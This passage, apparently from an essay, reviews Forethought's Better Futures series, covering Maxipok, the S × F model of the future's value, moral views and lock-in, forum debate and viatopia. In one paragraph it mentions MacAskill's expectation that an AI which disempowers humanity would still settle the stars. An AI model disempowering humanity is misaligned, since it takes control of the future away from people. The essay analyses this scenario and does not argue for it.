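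Another commenter objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be false. Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb. The commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had shown that better actions exist, but not that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed Maxipok. This seems fair. A third commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

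The second commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. Whether this is true depends on the moral view. Suppose that without a lock-in, the group pursuing the best use would get its tenth of the resources. On the fussy linear view, a regime that excluded this group would destroy almost all value, while one that halved its share would destroy only half. On the view that other uses are worth 0.8 times as much as the best use, excluding the group would only lower the future's value from 0.82 to 0.8. A lock-in would destroy 90% of the value on that view only if it stopped people from expanding or made their uses of resources much worse than the likely ones.

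Maxipok could also be right if the effects of everything except catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

### Surviving and flourishing

If Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, we need another way to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which we avoid it. *Supplement* (2025), from Forethought, the research organisation behind the *Better Futures* series, gives a simple model of the future's expected value as roughly S × F, where S is the probability that we survive this century without an existential catastrophe and F is the expected value of the future if we survive.

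Forethought illustrates the model with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1. A 1% cut in existential risk raises S from 0.8 to 0.802 and adds 0.0002 to the expected value. A 1% cut in the value lost after survival raises F from 0.1 to 0.109 and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

S × (1 − F) ÷ (F × (1 − S)).

The factor of 36 therefore depends heavily on F. If S stays at 0.8 and F is 0.7, the ratio is (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.7. If F is above 0.8, cutting existential risk is worth more.

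The next table keeps S at 0.8. On the linear views, a tenth of the resources in use goes to the best use.

| View | Average share of reachable resources used | F | Value of a 1% cut in lost flourishing, relative to a 1% cut in existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, other uses nearly worthless | 100% | 0.1 | 36 |
| Linear, other uses at 0.8 | 50% | 0.41 | 5.8 |
| Linear, other uses at 0.8 | 85% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
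| Linear, other uses at 0.8 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Bounded, low limit, few bads | Any large share | 0.98 (illustrative) | 0.08 |

These ratios measure only how much is at stake. Forethought also estimates that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, partly because people already want to stay alive. From the value the US government places on a statistical life, it calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Few people have a comparable wish to see distant galaxies used well. But Forethought also thinks flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable. One company or country can stockpile protective equipment, but rules for space or digital minds usually require many governments to agree.

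Forethought concludes that the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. If flourishing were instead 10 times as neglected but 100 times less tractable, every ratio in the table would fall by a factor of ten. The fussy linear view would still favour flourishing by 3.6 to 1, but the case with F at 0.7 would favour survival by about 6 to 1.

Forethought's further argument for prioritizing flourishing is that the worlds we save from catastrophe are probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 0.01 and a 38% risk. If we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the probability that our world is badly run rises to 95%, and the expected value of F falls from 0.1 to 0.019. Saving the world is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth.

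This argument is also much weaker on an accepting view. If F is 0.79 in the well-run world and 0.61 in the badly run one, the gap is the same but the average is 0.7. After a narrow escape, the expected value of F falls only to about 0.62, so saving the world keeps almost nine tenths of its value.

The possibility of aliens makes less difference. Forethought thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did, in which case some of what humanity achieves only replaces what they would have done. Suppose aliens would on average use half the resources we would have used, and use them as well as we would, and the two civilisations would split these resources evenly if they met. By Forethought's formula, an F of 0.1 then falls to about 0.08 and the ratio rises from 36 to 48, while an F of 0.7 falls to about 0.64 and the ratio rises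 from 1.7 to 2.3.

In the model, a future also counts as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.001 of zero. On a fussier linear view, more of the ordinary futures fall within that range, so setting S as high as 0.8 is harder to justify.

### What matters most on each view

On a linear view that is fussy about use, the most important question is who decides how resources are used. If nearly all value comes from the people who pursue the best use, doubling their share of resources doubles the value of the future. MacAskill and Assadi suggest increasing the influence of better moral worldviews, even slightly, before space settlement begins. One could also delay settlement until people have had time to reflect.

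People might come to pursue the good simply by becoming rich. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is the number of star systems she spends on herself and y is the number she spends on doing good. To maximize her satisfaction, she keeps a million for herself and spends the rest on doing good. If she owns a galaxy of 10¹¹ star systems, 99.999% of it goes to doing good. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish wishes don't level off like this. Someone might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems.

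MacAskill makes a similar point about AI. He expects that AI would still settle the stars in nearly every scenario in which it disempowers humanity, so he thinks AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one. On a fussy linear view, who guides the future could determine nearly all of its value. On an accepting view, an AI civilisation might do about as well as ours if it creates what is valuable on that view.

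With a linear view that accepts many uses, surviving and expanding matter most. In the table's second row, people use half of the reachable resources. Using all of them at the same average efficiency would raise F from 0.41 to 0.82, while making the best use of the half already in use would raise it only to 0.5. The ratio of 5.8 favours flourishing over survival, but most of the possible gain comes from using more resources rather than from changing people's values. If people used 85% of reachable resources instead, the gains from expansion and from better use would be closer in size (0.12 and 0.15).

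On a bounded view with a low limit, if ordinary uses of resources are good and harm is rare, survival is the first priority and expansion adds little. If ordinary uses are poor, humanity also needs to expand widely or put some resources to near-best use. A small group could provide that near-best use without persuading anyone else.

If a bounded view counts bads separately from goods, preventing bads becomes the priority. The group with a tenth of the resources supplies all the goods such a view requires, so the value of the future depends almost entirely on whether any other group creates suffering. Increasing the first group's share would be less useful than setting minimum standards for everyone, such as a ban on torturing digital minds, before the groups move out of one another's reach. If enough suffering is likely, F becomes negative and a higher chance of survival makes the expected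 outcome worse. Forethought's calculations assume that F is positive.

To support the idea that badness has no limit, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the solar system's resources will sustain a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A technology might painlessly end civilisation before this begins, but would otherwise make the hell ten times as large. They find it fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. If so, one should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%, although their text states this threshold the wrong way round, as a chance below 10%.

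One forum commenter doubted that the far future would contain many lives worse than nothing, because beings who preferred to die could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates to threaten altruists. His argument applies only to beings who understand their situation and are able to end their lives, which excludes most animals and any digital mind that only its owner can shut down. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of the series to keep its argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

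### Should anyone aim at a narrow target?

In the April 2026 forum discussion, a reader who leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether we should aim at it. He adapted the essay's analogy of a ship sailing to an island. In his version, society is the ship, already passing through better and worse waters, and we could improve it so that it reliably moves into better ones. We would probably never reach the island this way, but the series itself suggests that we would probably miss it even if we aimed at it, and steady improvement would at least do some good along the way.

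Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy can mislead, since it matters how well things go on board and the best futures may not form one separate region. He distinguished two worries. The first is that the strategy most likely to produce a great future might have a lower expected value than others. For example, someone might concentrate power massively and hope that whoever held it made the right decisions. Moorhouse found this fairly plausible. He said making great futures more likely is only a heuristic for increasing expected value, much as Maxipok is.

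The second worry is that the strategy with the highest expected value might be a long shot that usually ends in a mediocre or bad future. Moorhouse answered that someone can believe a plan has the highest expected value without believing it is right to carry it out. He also hoped that aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones would require similar actions in practice, since concentrated power looks bad for both.

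A linear view supports the reader more than he claimed, because small gains count as much far from the target as near it. But how fussy the view is determines which improvements are worth making. Suppose a tenth of resources go to the best use and the rest go to uses a billionth as good. Making all those other uses twice as good adds less than a billionth of the value of the best possible future. Moving 18 of 20 billion galaxies to the best use would add as much. If the other uses are instead 0.8 times as good as the best, raising them to 0.9 adds 0.09 of that value, which is almost as much as the tenth put to the best use contributes in total.

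The reader also mentioned a problem from Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, that the nearest improvement sometimes takes us further from the ideal. For example, a treaty that divided all of space among existing nations might make the coming century more peaceful but leave nothing for people who later discovered a much better use for it. Moorhouse's hope that the two approaches will agree doesn't settle cases like this.

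In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill favours a third approach, which he calls viatopia. It means getting society into a state from which it can steer itself towards something truly good. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. He thinks that utopias have a bad record because we don't yet know what an ideal future looks like, and that fixing obvious problems one at a time risks missing threats to our existence. Forethought suggests that viatopia might involve keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging collective debate so that better arguments win over time.

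This is a better aim than a fixed ideal for anyone unsure which uses of resources are best. But if a fussy linear view is correct, people also have to act on what they discover. One commenter under *Against Maxipok* thought that most of our expected impact depends on whether humanity reflects comprehensively, and on what share of resources people then use in line with its conclusions. If everyone took part in the reflection but the owners of only a tenth of the resources changed their plans, the future would still be worth about 0.1.
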